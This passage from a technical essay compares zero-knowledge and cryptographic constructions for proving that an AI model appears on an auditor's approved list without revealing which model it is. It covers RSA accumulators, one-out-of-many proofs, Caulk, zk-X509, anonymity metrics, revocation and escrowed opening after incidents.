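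Anyone who can factor the modulus can forge a proof. Since $77 = 7 \times 11$, powers modulo 77 repeat with a period that divides $6 \times 10 = 60$. Suppose a forger wants to pass off the unlisted number 23. Because $23 \times 47 = 1081 = 18 \times 60 + 1$, raising a number to the power 47 undoes raising it to the power 23. The forger computes $46^{47} \equiv 51$, and $51^{23}$ does equal 46 modulo 77. The construction formally requires the strong RSA assumption, which is that nobody without the factors can find a root of a given number, even if they can choose any exponent above 1.

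So far the check reveals both the entry and its witness. *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2002) shows how to prove in zero knowledge that an entry passes the check. The prover publishes the witness multiplied by a random power of another base and proves that the equation holds after accounting for that factor. The prover must also prove that the entry lies in the allowed range, because otherwise it could use the entry 1, whose witness is $A$ itself.

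Their paper also covers changes to the list. To add a prime $p$, the auditor raises $A$ to the power $p$, and each developer does the same to its witness. When an entry is removed, the remaining developers can update their witnesses without the auditor's help. For example, if the auditor removes 17, the accumulator becomes 30. The developer with entry 13, whose old witness is 18, uses $4 \times 13 - 3 \times 17 = 1$ and computes $30^4 / 18^3$ modulo 77. The powers are 37 and 57, and $2 \times 57 = 114 \equiv 37$, so the new witness is 2, which is correct because $2^{13} \equiv 30$.

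Accumulators can also prove that an entry is absent, which helps with revocation. Suppose 13 and 17 are withdrawn certificates and the developer's is 23. The accumulator of withdrawn certificates is $2^{13 \times 17} = 2^{221} \equiv 46$ modulo 77. Because 23 shares no factor with 221, we can find whole numbers, here 5 and 48, such that $5 \times 221 - 48 \times 23 = 1$. Therefore $46^5 \equiv 2 \cdot D^{23} \equiv 65$ modulo 77, where $D = 2^{48} \equiv 36$. Someone holding a withdrawn certificate cannot find such whole numbers, because 13 and 17 each share a factor with 221.

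### One-out-of-many proofs

One-out-of-many proofs descend from ring signatures. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman (2001), in *How to Leak a Secret*, imagined a cabinet member who wants a journalist to know that a story comes from the cabinet, but not from whom. The leaker collects the other ministers' public RSA keys, for which nobody's cooperation is needed. With minister $i$'s public key anyone can turn a number $x_i$ into $y_i$, but only minister $i$ can go back from $y_i$ to $x_i$. For three ministers, a signature is a starting value $v$ and three numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$ with

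$$\mathrm{Enc}_k\big(y_3 \oplus \mathrm{Enc}_k(y_2 \oplus \mathrm{Enc}_k(y_1 \oplus v))\big) = v,$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}_k$ is a cipher, its key $k$ is the hash of the message, and $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit. The leaker picks $v$ and the other ministers' numbers at random, works out the one $y$ that closes the ring, and uses a private key to find the matching $x$. The journalist cannot tell which number came last.

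The signature contains a number for every member. With 2,048-bit keys, it takes up about two kilobytes for eight members and more than 250 megabytes for a million. *One-Out-of-Many Proofs* (Groth and Kohlweiss, 2015) reduced this to a length that grows with the logarithm of the number of members.

In this construction, anyone can compute $c_i = E - e_iG$ for each listed entry $e_i$. If $E$ commits to entry 6, then $c_6 = rH$, which is a commitment to zero, and none of the others is. The developer has to prove that it can open one of the eight $c_i$ to zero without revealing which one.

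The prover writes its entry's position in binary, which is 101 for entry 6 because positions start at 0. It commits to each bit $b_j$ and proves that each is 0 or 1. After receiving a random challenge $x$, it reveals $f_j = b_jx + a_j$, where $a_j$ is a random mask. For every position on the list, the verifier multiplies three factors, one for each bit of that position, using $f_j$ if the bit is 1 and $x - f_j$ if it is 0. At position 101 the factors are $x + a_1$, $x - a_2$ and $x + a_3$, so the product has an $x^3$ term. At every other position at least one factor is just a mask or its negative, so the product has no $x^3$ term.

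The verifier then adds up all eight commitments, each multiplied by its product $p_i(x)$. The sum is $x^3c_6$ plus terms in lower powers of $x$. Before learning $x$, the developer had to send three points that cancel the lower terms, so the final check is

$$\sum_i p_i(x)\,c_i - D_0 - xD_1 - x^2D_2 = zH,$$

with $z$ a number that the developer reveals. If $E$ held an unlisted value, the $x^3$ term would leave a multiple of $G$, and the developer could not have cancelled it without knowing $x$ in advance.

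For a list of $2^n$ entries, the proof has $4n$ points and $3n + 1$ numbers. At 32 bytes each, they take up 704 bytes for eight entries and about 4.5 kilobytes for a million. The verifier must go through the whole list, but the products $p_i(x)$ add up to exactly $x^n$, so it can combine the entries as ordinary numbers and needs only a few operations on curve points. Nobody holds a master secret. Soundness rests on the assumption that nobody can find the number linking $G$ and $H$, the same discrete logarithm assumption that makes Pedersen commitments binding.

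### Lookup arguments with hidden positions

A lookup argument proves that one or more committed values all occur in a public table. Caulk, by Zapico, Buterin and colleagues (2022), does this while hiding the positions.

The table is a polynomial $f$ whose values at $N$ agreed points are the entries. The points are the powers of a number $\omega$ with $\omega^N = 1$, so entry $i$ is $f(\omega^i)$. The public commitment is $F = f(\tau)G_1$, where $\tau$ is a number that nobody may know. If $f(\omega^i) = e$, then $X - \omega^i$ divides $f(X) - e$ without remainder. Call the quotient $q(X)$. A prover who didn't mind revealing the entry and its position would send $q(\tau)G_1$, and the verifier would check

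$$\langle F - eG_1,\, G_2\rangle = \langle q(\tau)G_1,\, (\tau - \omega^i)G_2\rangle.$$

To hide $e$, Caulk puts the commitment $E$ in its place, with $G_1$ as the base point $G$. To hide $i$, the prover multiplies $\tau - \omega^i$ by a random $a$, divides the quotient by the same $a$, and adds another random term so that the quotient reveals nothing either. The check becomes

$$\langle F - E,\, G_2\rangle = \langle Q, Z\rangle\,\langle H, S\rangle,$$

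where $Z = a(\tau - \omega^i)G_2$, $Q$ is the masked quotient, and $S$ is a point that cancels the random terms.

The polynomial $f$ also has values outside the $N$ agreed points, so a cheating prover could look for another point where $f$ equals the number of an unaudited model. Caulk therefore includes a proof that the hidden point is a power of $\omega$. The length of this proof does not depend on $N$.

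Zapico and colleagues report that Caulk's prover is about 100 times faster than one that proves a Merkle path in a circuit, even when the Merkle tree uses a hash designed for circuits. Part of the saving comes from computing the quotients for the whole table beforehand, which takes on the order of $N \log N$ steps. Caulk's security depends on no one knowing the setup secret $\tau$, because anyone who knew it could open the table to any value. The setup therefore needs a ceremony in which many people each contribute a share of the secret and then destroy it. The secret is safe if at least one participant is honest, but no one can check afterwards that one was.

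### The five constructions compared

In the table, $N$ is the number of entries.

| | Merkle path in a circuit | Signed entries | RSA accumulator | One-out-of-many | Caulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | None or a ceremony, depending on the proof system | Auditor's signing key | Modulus with secret factors | None | Ceremony |
| Proof size | Hundreds of bytes to hundreds of kilobytes, depending on the proof system | 176 bytes | A few kilobytes | 704 bytes for 8 entries, 4.5 KB for a million | Fixed |
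| Prover work | About $\log_2 N$ hashes in a circuit | A few curve operations | A few large powers | About $N \log_2 N$ multiplications | About $\log_2 N$ steps after preparation |
| Verifier work | Small, grows slowly with $N$ | A few pairings | A few large powers | About $N$ multiplications | A few pairings |
| Updating the list | New root, and a new path for every developer | One signature to add; new key and re-signing to remove | New accumulator, and a new witness for every developer | Publish the new list | New commitment, and a new quotient for every developer |
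| Assumption | No hash collisions, plus whatever the proof system needs | Strong Diffie–Hellman | Strong RSA | Discrete logarithm | Strong Diffie–Hellman and related assumptions |
| Resists quantum computers | Yes, if the tree and the proof system both use only suitable hashes | No | No | No | No |

A registry of audited AI models might have a few thousand entries, and a developer might make a few proofs a week. At that scale, speed matters less than who could forge a proof without leaving a trace. A stolen signing key, a leaked factor or a surviving copy of $\tau$ allows forgeries that pass against the auditor's genuine published values. By contrast, a thief who stole the key an auditor uses to sign Merkle roots would have to publish a different root, which other customers could notice. One-out-of-many proofs have no such secret, and they take little computation for a list this short, so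 they look like the best of the four for a small registry, provided that discrete logarithms stay hard to compute.

### What a hash collision would allow

With a Merkle tree, a developer who could find hash collisions could prepare two model files with the same digest, one harmless and one harmful, and submit the harmless one. The auditor would test it, accept it and list its digest. The developer could then prove membership for the harmful model, which the auditor never saw. The proof would be valid, so fixing the circuit would not help.

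Something like this has happened with website certificates. In *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and the Creation of a Rogue CA Certificate* (2009), Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues describe buying an ordinary certificate from a commercial authority that still used MD5, an old hash function. They had built a second certificate with the same digest, so the authority's signature was valid for both. The second certificate made its holder a certificate authority too.

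The attacker in this scenario chooses both files, which makes the search much easier than matching a digest already on the list. With a sound 256-bit hash, finding some colliding pair takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, while matching a given digest takes about $2^{256}$. An auditor can force the attacker into the harder task by drawing a random value after receiving the file and prepending it to the weights before hashing. A pair prepared in advance will then almost certainly not collide.

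Quantum computers would weaken, but not break, hashes that do not depend on number theory. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026), the best generic quantum search finds collisions in an $n$-bit hash in about $2^{n/3}$ steps instead of $2^{n/2}$, and needs a very large quantum memory. For a 256-bit hash, that is still about $2^{85}$ steps. Orchard's tree uses a hash built from an elliptic curve, so a large quantum computer could easily find collisions in it.

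### Poseidon

Ordinary hashes need many constraints in a circuit because they work on bits, while most circuits work on large numbers. According to Ivezic, one step of a hash like SHA-256 takes up to tens of thousands of constraints, while one run of Poseidon, a hash published in 2019 for use in proofs, takes hundreds. If the figures were 25,000 and 300, a path of twenty hashes would take 500,000 constraints with a hash like SHA-256, assuming one step per hash, and 6,000 with Poseidon.

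Poseidon keeps a short row of numbers and mixes them in rounds. Each round adds fixed constants, raises either every number (in a full round) or just one (in a partial round) to a small power such as the cube, and multiplies the row by a fixed matrix. A common version for the 31-bit field KoalaBear uses 16 numbers, eight full rounds and twenty partial rounds. This simple structure makes Poseidon efficient to prove, but it also lets an attacker write the whole hash as polynomial equations and try to solve them.

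The Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the Ethereum blockchain, has paid researchers to look for attacks on Poseidon. Most of its challenges use versions with fewer rounds and ask for an input that has a fixed part equal to zero and gives an output with a zero in a fixed place. Khovratovich (2026), in *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026*, lists an April solution for the KoalaBear field with six full and six partial rounds, and another submitted in May with eight partial rounds. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026), in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*, solved several earlier challenges, all on shortened versions.

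*How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026) appears to come much closer, with an attack that covers 28 of 31 rounds of a wider KoalaBear version. But the three missing rounds are full rounds from the start of the hash, where the mixing is strongest. With one of those rounds restored, the attack reaches 20 rounds in total. It also targets the zero-finding problem, and solving that does not by itself produce two models with the same digest.

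In April 2026 someone claimed a $32,000 prize for finding a partial collision in the full Poseidon hash: two inputs whose outputs agree in three numbers. Three 31-bit numbers make 93 bits, and trial and error finds a match of that length in roughly $2^{47}$ attempts, so winning the prize did not require any weakness in Poseidon. Seven matching numbers, which the Foundation counts as a full collision, would take about $2^{108}$ attempts by the same method.

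*Midpoint Reset* (Jo, 2026) presents a collision in all sixteen output numbers through all 28 rounds. However, Jo chose the matrix after the round constants were fixed and tailored it to the collision. The matrix still passed the standard checks. The result doesn't affect a registry that uses the published Poseidon constants and matrix, but it shows that a supplier who can choose the matrix could build in a back door. Auditors should accept parameters only if they know how the designer generated them.

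Poseidon2, a faster successor, fared worse. In *Skipping Class*, Merz and Rodríguez García (2026) exploited its simpler matrices to bypass some rounds. For one recommended set of parameters, this reduced the work of the best algebraic collision attack by a factor of $2^{106}$, but the hash still meets its claimed security level because its designers had left a wide margin. The Foundation moved its challenges back to the original Poseidon, whose matrix mixes more thoroughly. Khovratovich explains the move using the matrix's branch number, which measures how widely a small change spreads. Skipping $m$ rounds, for even $m$, is possible only if the branch number is at most $4t/m$, where $t$ is the length of the row. Skipping four rounds would therefore require a branch number of at most $t$, but Poseidon's matrix has a branch number of $t + 1$, the highest possible.

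On 13 August 2026 the Foundation's researcher Justin Drake announced that it was dropping Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer in favour of a conventional hash family, either SHA or BLAKE. According to Ivezic, no published attack breaks a recommended version of Poseidon at full length, and the decision came from progress in proof systems. Newer proof systems compute directly on bits, so they handle ordinary hashes well. One prototype, Flock, proves 42,100 SHA-256 steps a second on a single processor core. A path of twenty SHA-256 hashes takes about forty steps, though Flock reaches its speed on large batches and a single path would gain less. Its developers advise against using it in production. Drake's announcement is not binding. Ethereum's independent development teams have not adopted the change, and existing systems can keep using Poseidon.

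In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview also improved on known attacks against Poseidon, but by less than a factor of ten, in the same research campaign that broke a candidate standard for digital signatures. Ivezic calls this mildly reassuring. The case for SHA-256 in a registry therefore depends less on any attack than on how long the list must last. Poseidon is efficient to prove only in proof systems built over its own field, so using Poseidon digests ties the list to those systems, while SHA-256 digests would remain usable if the proof system changed. Until bit-based provers mature, SHA-256 makes proofs slower. A team also needs a sound SHA-256 circuit, and zkSecurity found that the library behind Orchard's circuit lacks one.

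### How far factoring has come

Two factorizations in September 2026 tested RSA accumulators more directly. On 3 September Eric Lu, of the coding company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computation at about 4,900 GPU-days, or roughly $414,000. On 19 September Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, so anyone can multiply them and check. The computation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, about 30 GPU-years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI*.

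Both used the general number field sieve, the best method known for ordinary computers. AI agents helped move the software to GPUs and tune it, but neither record came from a new algorithm. That makes it possible to estimate the distance to larger keys. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Quantum Woof*, give the sieve's running time, which for a number $N$, leaving out a correction that shrinks as $N$ grows, is

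$$\exp\!\big((64/9)^{1/3}\,(\ln N)^{1/3}\,(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\big).$$

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder than factoring RSA-896 and would take some 900 GPU-years. The 2,048 GPUs that factored RSA-896 would need about five months, so a 1,024-bit modulus is too weak for a registry. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the smallest size in common use, is $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ times harder than factoring RSA-896, which matches the figure on the website *Is RSA broken* (2026). It would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

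An accumulator's modulus should have a larger security margin than a website's key, because websites replace their keys routinely but a registry keeps one modulus for as long as its witnesses remain in use. Anyone who factors that modulus can forge membership for any model. Using a 3,072-bit modulus adds little overhead.

A different attack works against raw RSA, in which a device raises any number it receives to a secret power. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that billions of queries to such a device reduce the number of operations needed to break a 2,048-bit key from $2^{112}$ to $2^{90}$. An accumulator doesn't allow these queries, because an auditor who knows the factors takes roots only of its own accumulator value. The auditor should never take roots of numbers that others send in.

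### Quantum computers and undisclosed weaknesses

Shor's algorithm would break all four alternatives to the Merkle path, because it can factor numbers and find discrete logarithms in polynomial time on a large quantum computer. Nobody has built a suitable machine, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that, in a paper of 23 November 2026, researchers used AI to make the theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient.

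Ordinary computers may threaten these constructions before quantum computers do. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not name the affected systems, but they see no immediate threat to the public and report that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Those standards mainly replace methods based on factoring and discrete logarithms, and both companies plan to adopt them by the middle of 2027. The statement doesn't establish that either problem has become easier, but all four alternatives depend on one or the other. An auditor choosing a construction now cannot assume that a break would be made public.

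Lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new standards, can also support signed entries and ring signatures, usually with larger proofs. Designers often choose lattices with extra algebraic structure to reduce the sizes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack that exploits this structure. The attack needs far too many resources to threaten the current standards, but the group expects improvements and considers mainstream lattices without the structure better supported. A Merkle tree of SHA-256 digests, with a proof system that also uses only hashes, avoids both number theory and lattices, but its proofs can run to hundreds of kilobytes.

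Breaking the underlying assumption later would not expose every old proof. The masks in a one-out-of-many proof are uniformly random, so a customer who keeps the proof and later buys a quantum computer still cannot work out the entry's position on the list from it. The tag beside the proof could identify the developer if the registry published each developer's elliptic-curve public key. The customer could then compute all the private keys, recompute every developer's tags for that month, and find the match. The salted hash in each entry prevents this, unless the developer has used the same key in public elsewhere.

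## zk-X509: a certificate from one of several approved issuers

The constructions so far hide an entry on one auditor's list. If several auditors issue certificates, checking a certificate normally requires the issuer's public key, which identifies the issuer. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (Xie, Song and Cai, 2025) gives the example of a credential from a particular university or local government, which reveals where its holder studies or lives. The identity of an AI auditor that tests only medical models, or works mostly for one laboratory, would reveal about as much.

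*zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) lets the holder of an identity certificate register an address on the Ethereum blockchain as belonging to someone with a valid certificate, without revealing the certificate or its issuer. X.509 is the standard format for the digital certificates that websites, companies and some governments use. A certificate contains its holder's name, public key and an expiry date, and the certificate authority that issues it signs it. In Korea, about 20 million people use such certificates for banking and government services.

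### The statement and the tree of authorities

The operator publishes a list of accepted authorities. Each leaf of a Merkle tree is the SHA-256 hash of one authority's public key, and a program on the blockchain, called a contract, stores the root $M$. The holder proves that it knows a certificate $c$, an authority's key $pk_A$ with its path $\pi$, and three signatures such that

$$\mathrm{Path}(H(pk_A), \pi) = M, \qquad \mathrm{Ver}(pk_A, c, \sigma_A) = 1,$$

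$$\mathrm{Ver}(pk_c, m, \sigma_1) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Ver}(pk_c, m', \sigma_2) = 1, \qquad N = H(\sigma_2 \,\|\, i).$$

$\mathrm{Ver}$ checks a signature, and $pk_c$ is the holder's public key, which the certificate contains. The message $m$ includes the holder's address and the time, so nobody else can reuse the proof. The message $m'$ is fixed for each registry. $N$ is the nullifier, and the counter $i$ lets the operator allow several addresses per certificate. The proof also covers the certificate's dates and a check against the authority's revocation list.

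The tree contains only the authorities. Each certificate is checked by its authority's signature instead of a path, as with signed entries, so nobody has to publish a list of 20 million people. The program always hashes the smaller of two neighbours first, so it doesn't need to record which is on the left and which is on the right. This ordering does not prevent second-preimage attacks, such as passing off an inner node as a leaf, although Bak says it does. That substitution fails here, even without the tags described earlier, because a leaf's content must be a valid public key, and two hashes side by side are not one.

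The holder's private key never enters the proof, which covers only the signatures $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ made by the operating system's key store. A developer could keep its key in secure hardware in the same way, but leaving the key out of the proof weakens the nullifier. Bak's argument that nobody can register twice assumes that one key always gives the same signature on $m'$. This is true of the RSA signatures in zk-X509, but the system also accepts ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that needs a fresh number for each signature. Honest software derives that number from the message, but a verifier can't tell whether it did. A dishonest holder with direct access to the key can therefore make many valid signatures on $m'$, each of which gives a new nullifier. Hashing the private key inside the circuit, as in the tag $H(\sigma \,\|\, k)$, prevents this, but the key then has to enter the proof.

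### What it costs and what stays public

Bak wrote the statement as an ordinary program and ran it in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a given program ran correctly. With RSA certificates that an authority signs directly, the program takes 17.4 million processor cycles. The three signature checks take about 99% of these cycles and checking the path to $M$ takes about 40,000, so hiding the issuer adds almost no computation to checking a hidden certificate. With ECDSA on the common P-256 curve, the total falls to 11.8 million. Bak gives the proving time as about five minutes on an Apple M1 in one place and 102 seconds on a multi-core processor in another. Verification on Ethereum takes an estimated 300,000 gas, the network's unit of computation, compared with 21,000 for a simple payment.

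Thirteen values are public, including $M$, the nullifier, the holder's address, the time of the proof and the certificate's expiry date. Four of the others are hashes of the holder's country, organisation, unit and name, which the holder can leave blank.

Bak defines issuer hiding as a game in which the adversary knows two authorities and receives a proof about a certificate from one of them, chosen by coin toss. The issuer is hidden if the adversary cannot guess which one it is noticeably better than chance. Bak's argument that zk-X509 meets this definition covers only $M$ and the proof, which look the same in both cases. But the adversary also sees the expiry date. Korean certificates last one year and Estonian ones up to five, so a certificate with three years left cannot be Korean. The guarantee therefore holds only between certificates whose other public values look alike. Bak lists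 the expiry date as a leak in the privacy analysis and leaves rounding it to future work.

### When the hidden issuer is an AI auditor

zk-X509 proves a fact about a person. For a model, the auditor would sign a certificate that contains the model's digest and the developer's public key. The developer would prove that the digest in the certificate is the one inside its commitment $C$, and that the auditor's key is under the root of approved auditors.

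Hiding which auditor issued an AI certificate makes sense only if all the approved auditors apply a common standard. National identity offices all certify roughly the same fact, as the law requires, but AI auditors choose their own tests. One "pass" may stand for weeks of attempts to break the model and another for a questionnaire. A hospital that accepts a certificate from any of five hidden auditors can count only on what the least demanding of the five requires. Developers with a certificate from the strictest auditor therefore have a reason to name it, and once they do, the hospital will suspect everyone else of having used a weak one.

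*Differential Trust* (2026) handles unequal issuers by giving each a weight. The holder proves that its issuers' weights reach a claimed total without showing which issuers contributed. The scheme also pads the list with dummy issuers of zero weight, for example 100 dummies among 50 real issuers. Padding helps only while the verifier cannot tell the dummies from the real issuers, and a hospital would know which auditors exist.

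Certificates from different auditors also have different fields. Xie and colleagues pad every credential to the same length so that the format doesn't reveal the issuer, but a buyer's request can still narrow down who it is. If the hospital asks for a certificate that covers dosage advice and only two auditors test that, the hospital learns that the developer's auditor is one of those two.

### Measuring what is hidden

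The size of the anonymity set says little if some entries are much likelier than others. Suppose that, before any proof arrives, the verifier gives entry $i$ the probability $p_i$. Min-entropy measures how well the verifier's best single guess would do:

$$H_\infty = -\log_2\big(\max_i p_i\big).$$

With $H_\infty$ bits, that guess is right with probability $2^{-H_\infty}$. Bak applies this to a registry that accepts Korean, Estonian and German certificates, which have about 20 million, 1.3 million and 46 million holders. A guess of "German" is right 68% of the time, so the authority has just over half a bit of anonymity. The same proof hides the person much better, with 26 bits if all 67 million holders are equally likely. Bak suggests that ten or more authorities with over five million holders each would give more than three bits. That is true only if each authority has less than an eighth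 of all holders, because a share of one eighth gives exactly three bits.

For a registry of 20 equally likely models, $H_\infty = \log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. If the hospital thinks one model has a probability of one half, $H_\infty$ falls to 1 bit, however the other half is spread over the remaining 19. If it is spread evenly, the Shannon entropy is 3.1 bits, about the same as for nearly nine equally likely models. Shannon entropy is misleading for a developer who wants to know how often a simple guess will expose it, because it averages over all the entries instead of using only the likeliest.

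The hospital is unlikely to start with equal priors, because it knows which developer it is dealing with. It may also know that the developer has a partnership with a model maker, has named a model in a job advertisement, or charges a price too low for the larger models.

### Dates, timing and list updates

Researchers have measured how much such side information reveals in deployed systems. In Tornado Cash, users pay a fixed sum into a pool on a blockchain and later withdraw it to another address, with a zero-knowledge proof that one of the deposits was theirs. In *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to deposits on three blockchains by looking for people who used the same address for both or sent money directly between their two addresses. Matching the remaining deposits to the next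 withdrawals in time added 15 to 22 percentage points, though they consider these matches less certain.

Researchers have reduced users' anonymity without breaking a proof. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such systems, cites a study in which behavioural clues shrank the anonymity sets of Tornado Cash's Ethereum pools by 27.34%, a loss of less than half a bit. Railgun, where users choose their own amounts, leaks more. In *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026) tied 17.65% of its withdrawals to a single deposit each. They also searched for amounts that add up, and this cut the median withdrawal's anonymity by 3.42 bits of Shannon entropy, which is like dividing the number of candidates by eleven.

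A pool with tens of thousands of deposits can lose 3.42 bits and still hide its users fairly well, but the same loss would leave fewer than two candidates in a registry of 20 models. The Railgun figure is not a forecast for a registry, which has no amounts, but a registry's dates can reveal a similar amount of information. If every certificate lasts a year and the auditor publishes the day it adds each entry, an exact expiry date narrows the candidates to the entries added on one day, often a single one. Rounding the expiry date to the quarter would leave about five of 20 models, or 2.3 bits of anonymity. A better design keeps the date secret and proves inside the circuit that it has not passed. zk-X509 publishes the date so that the contract can end a registration automatically, but a hospital can instead ask for a new proof every month.

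Changes to the list can also reveal which entry a proof refers to. If the auditor adds one entry on Tuesday and a developer sends its first proof on Wednesday, the hospital can guess the entry. Adding entries in quarterly batches makes this harder. If a supplier sends proofs for the same model in January and December, the hospital can also rule out every entry that was missing on either date. If six of the original 20 entries have been removed by December, 14 candidates remain.

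Weak clues matter more when the hospital already thinks one model is more likely than the others. Suppose that model has a probability of one half and the other 19 share the rest equally. A clue that rules out ten of the 19 raises the likeliest model's probability to 68%, the same as the German authority's in Bak's example.

A developer can also reveal who issued its certificate through its choice of anonymity set, the group of issuers it hides among. In the scheme by Xie and colleagues, the holder picks this set. If a developer uses the same certificate in two proofs, hiding among auditors A, B and C in the first and C, D and E in the second, it reveals that C is the issuer. Every developer should therefore use the whole list.

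### Withdrawing an entry

An auditor that finds a fault in a listed model has to withdraw its entry, and the developer must then be unable to prove membership. The simplest way is to delete the leaf and publish a new root. Palakodety (2025), in *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, sketches a system with two lists, in which the prover shows that its entry is under an allow root $A$ and absent under a block root $B$. The block list is a sparse Merkle tree, which has a leaf for every possible digest. Nearly all of its leaves are empty, and software can calculate the empty branches without storing them. A path to an empty leaf proves absence. For an entry $L$ the circuit checks

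$$\mathrm{Path}(L, \pi) = A \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Path}_L(\mathrm{empty}, \pi') = B,$$

where $\mathrm{Path}_L$ follows the route that the bits of $L$ dictate, and $L$ and both paths stay secret. Two lists cost more to prove than one, but the allow list then only ever grows, so outsiders can check that the auditor has not quietly removed anything. A regulator could also keep the block list while auditors keep the allow list.

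Xie and colleagues use a sorted list of revoked credentials instead. If the list contains 12, 31 and 58, the holder of credential 40 proves that 31 and 58 are neighbours on the list and that the credential's hidden number lies between them. The holder of 31 cannot do this, because 31 does not lie between any two neighbours. Each issuer has its own list, so the proof also hides which list it uses to avoid revealing the issuer. For 128 issuers with room for 32,768 revocations each, the proof took under half a second to make and 2 milliseconds to verify.

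A proof that an entry is absent from a list shows only that it was absent on the list's date. Xie and colleagues found that a 2021 scheme for hiding issuers did not account for this. Its issuers signed the two ends of an interval of valid credentials but did not tie those signatures to a date, so a holder could keep using the old signatures indefinitely after the issuer revoked the credential.

zk-X509 does check the date of the authority's revocation list, but the prover chooses which list to supply. A list issued before the revocation still passes until it runs out, typically after 24 to 72 hours. The specification also skips the check if the prover supplies no list at all, and no public value records that it did. The operator can close this gap by storing a revocation root in the contract, which every proof must then match.

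The proof covers only the day of registration. If the authority revokes the certificate a month later, the address stays registered until the certificate expires. The operator can cancel a registration by its nullifier, but only the holder can match a nullifier to a certificate, so the authority cannot tell the operator which registration to cancel. A hospital that keeps only one proof from the time of purchase has the same problem. It needs a new proof against a recent root at regular intervals, and a contract under which a missing proof counts as withdrawal of approval. But if the auditor blocks one entry on Monday and the supplier cannot produce its proof on Tuesday, the hospital knows which model it has been using.

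### Looking up the status without revealing the entry

Many systems leave the status check to the verifier, who must then know which entry to look up. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who shows one credential for transport and again at a hotel, disclosing different facts each time. Both companies look up the same position in the status list, so they can link the two uses. If they ask the issuer's server, the issuer also learns of both uses. An auditor that answered such requests would learn who every developer's customers are.

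In ShadowPath, the holder downloads the whole revocation state and looks up its own position. It then proves that, under a root the verifier selects, that position is empty or contains the fingerprint of some other credential. For a tree with $2^{50}$ positions, the median proof took 371.6 milliseconds to make and 3.70 milliseconds to verify on a laptop-class processor. A version with five levels instead of 50 took 2.11 seconds, because each level required a slow elliptic-curve check. That version's download reached 94 megabytes at 100,000 revocations. For a registry of 20 models, the download would be tiny, and everyone could fetch the full list each day whether they needed it or not, which would hide when a developer prepares a proof.

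The guarantee does not cover an issuer that colludes with the verifier. Each proof comes with a session value, which is a hash of the credential's identifier, the verifier's challenge, the date of the list and a random number visible to the verifier. The issuer knows all the identifiers, so the two can hash them one by one until the result matches. With 20 entries, that takes at most 20 attempts. Herbke and colleagues suggest that a real deployment should compute the session value from a secret that only the holder has, and a registry should do the same.

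A verifier that chooses the root could choose a false one. An auditor and a hospital acting together could invent a block list containing half of the entries and ask the developer for a proof against it. Whether the proof succeeded would show which half contains the developer's entry, and five such questions would be enough to identify one model among 20. The developer should therefore prove only against a root from a public record, where everyone sees the same one. Herbke and colleagues acknowledge that the naming system ShadowPath uses to distribute its roots cannot guarantee that everyone sees the same root.

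### Opening an entry after an incident

Suppose the tool gives dangerous advice at one hospital. Other hospitals may be using the same model through other developers. The tool's developer can identify the model by opening its commitment $C$, but it may refuse or have gone out of business. Herbke and colleagues acknowledge that private status checks can hinder legitimate investigations, and mention other credential systems that let an authorised party identify a holder.

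A registry could do this by having the developer encrypt its entry to a named authority. The authority chooses a private key $x$ and publishes $P = xG$. With each proof the developer draws a random $u$, sends

$$U = uG, \qquad V = LG + uP,$$

and proves that $L$ is the same leaf as the one in its hidden path. The hospital keeps $U$ and $V$. After an incident it passes them to the authority, which computes $V - xU = LG$, multiplies each listed leaf by $G$, and finds the match. The authority learns only the leaf, a salted hash, so it still needs the auditor to say which model the leaf stands for.

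The drawback is that privacy now depends on trusting the authority as well as on mathematics. Against an authority that can obtain the stored values, the proof protects privacy no better than the salted hash. The authority could open an entry under commercial or political pressure, and neither the developer nor the hospital would notice. A thief who copied $x$ could open every saved proof, including old ones. Splitting $x$ among five institutions, any three of which must cooperate, makes both abuse and theft less likely. A public log of openings would make abuse easier to detect, and Herbke and colleagues cite a design that uses blockchain contracts to make such tracing auditable. But a log records only the openings that go through it, so three colluding institutions could bypass it.

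If the auditor already knows which model is faulty, it can block that entry. Every developer that depends on the model will then fail its next monthly proof, so the affected hospitals find out without anyone decrypting anything. An authority is useful only when the trouble starts at a hospital and the developer will not or cannot help. To cover those cases, every developer has to attach $U$ and $V$ to every proof, which weakens the proof's long-term secrecy. A large quantum computer could calculate $x$ from $P$ and decrypt every pair that a customer had stored, although $C$ would stay hidden.

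## How a model earns its entry: cryptographic audits and their 2026 repair

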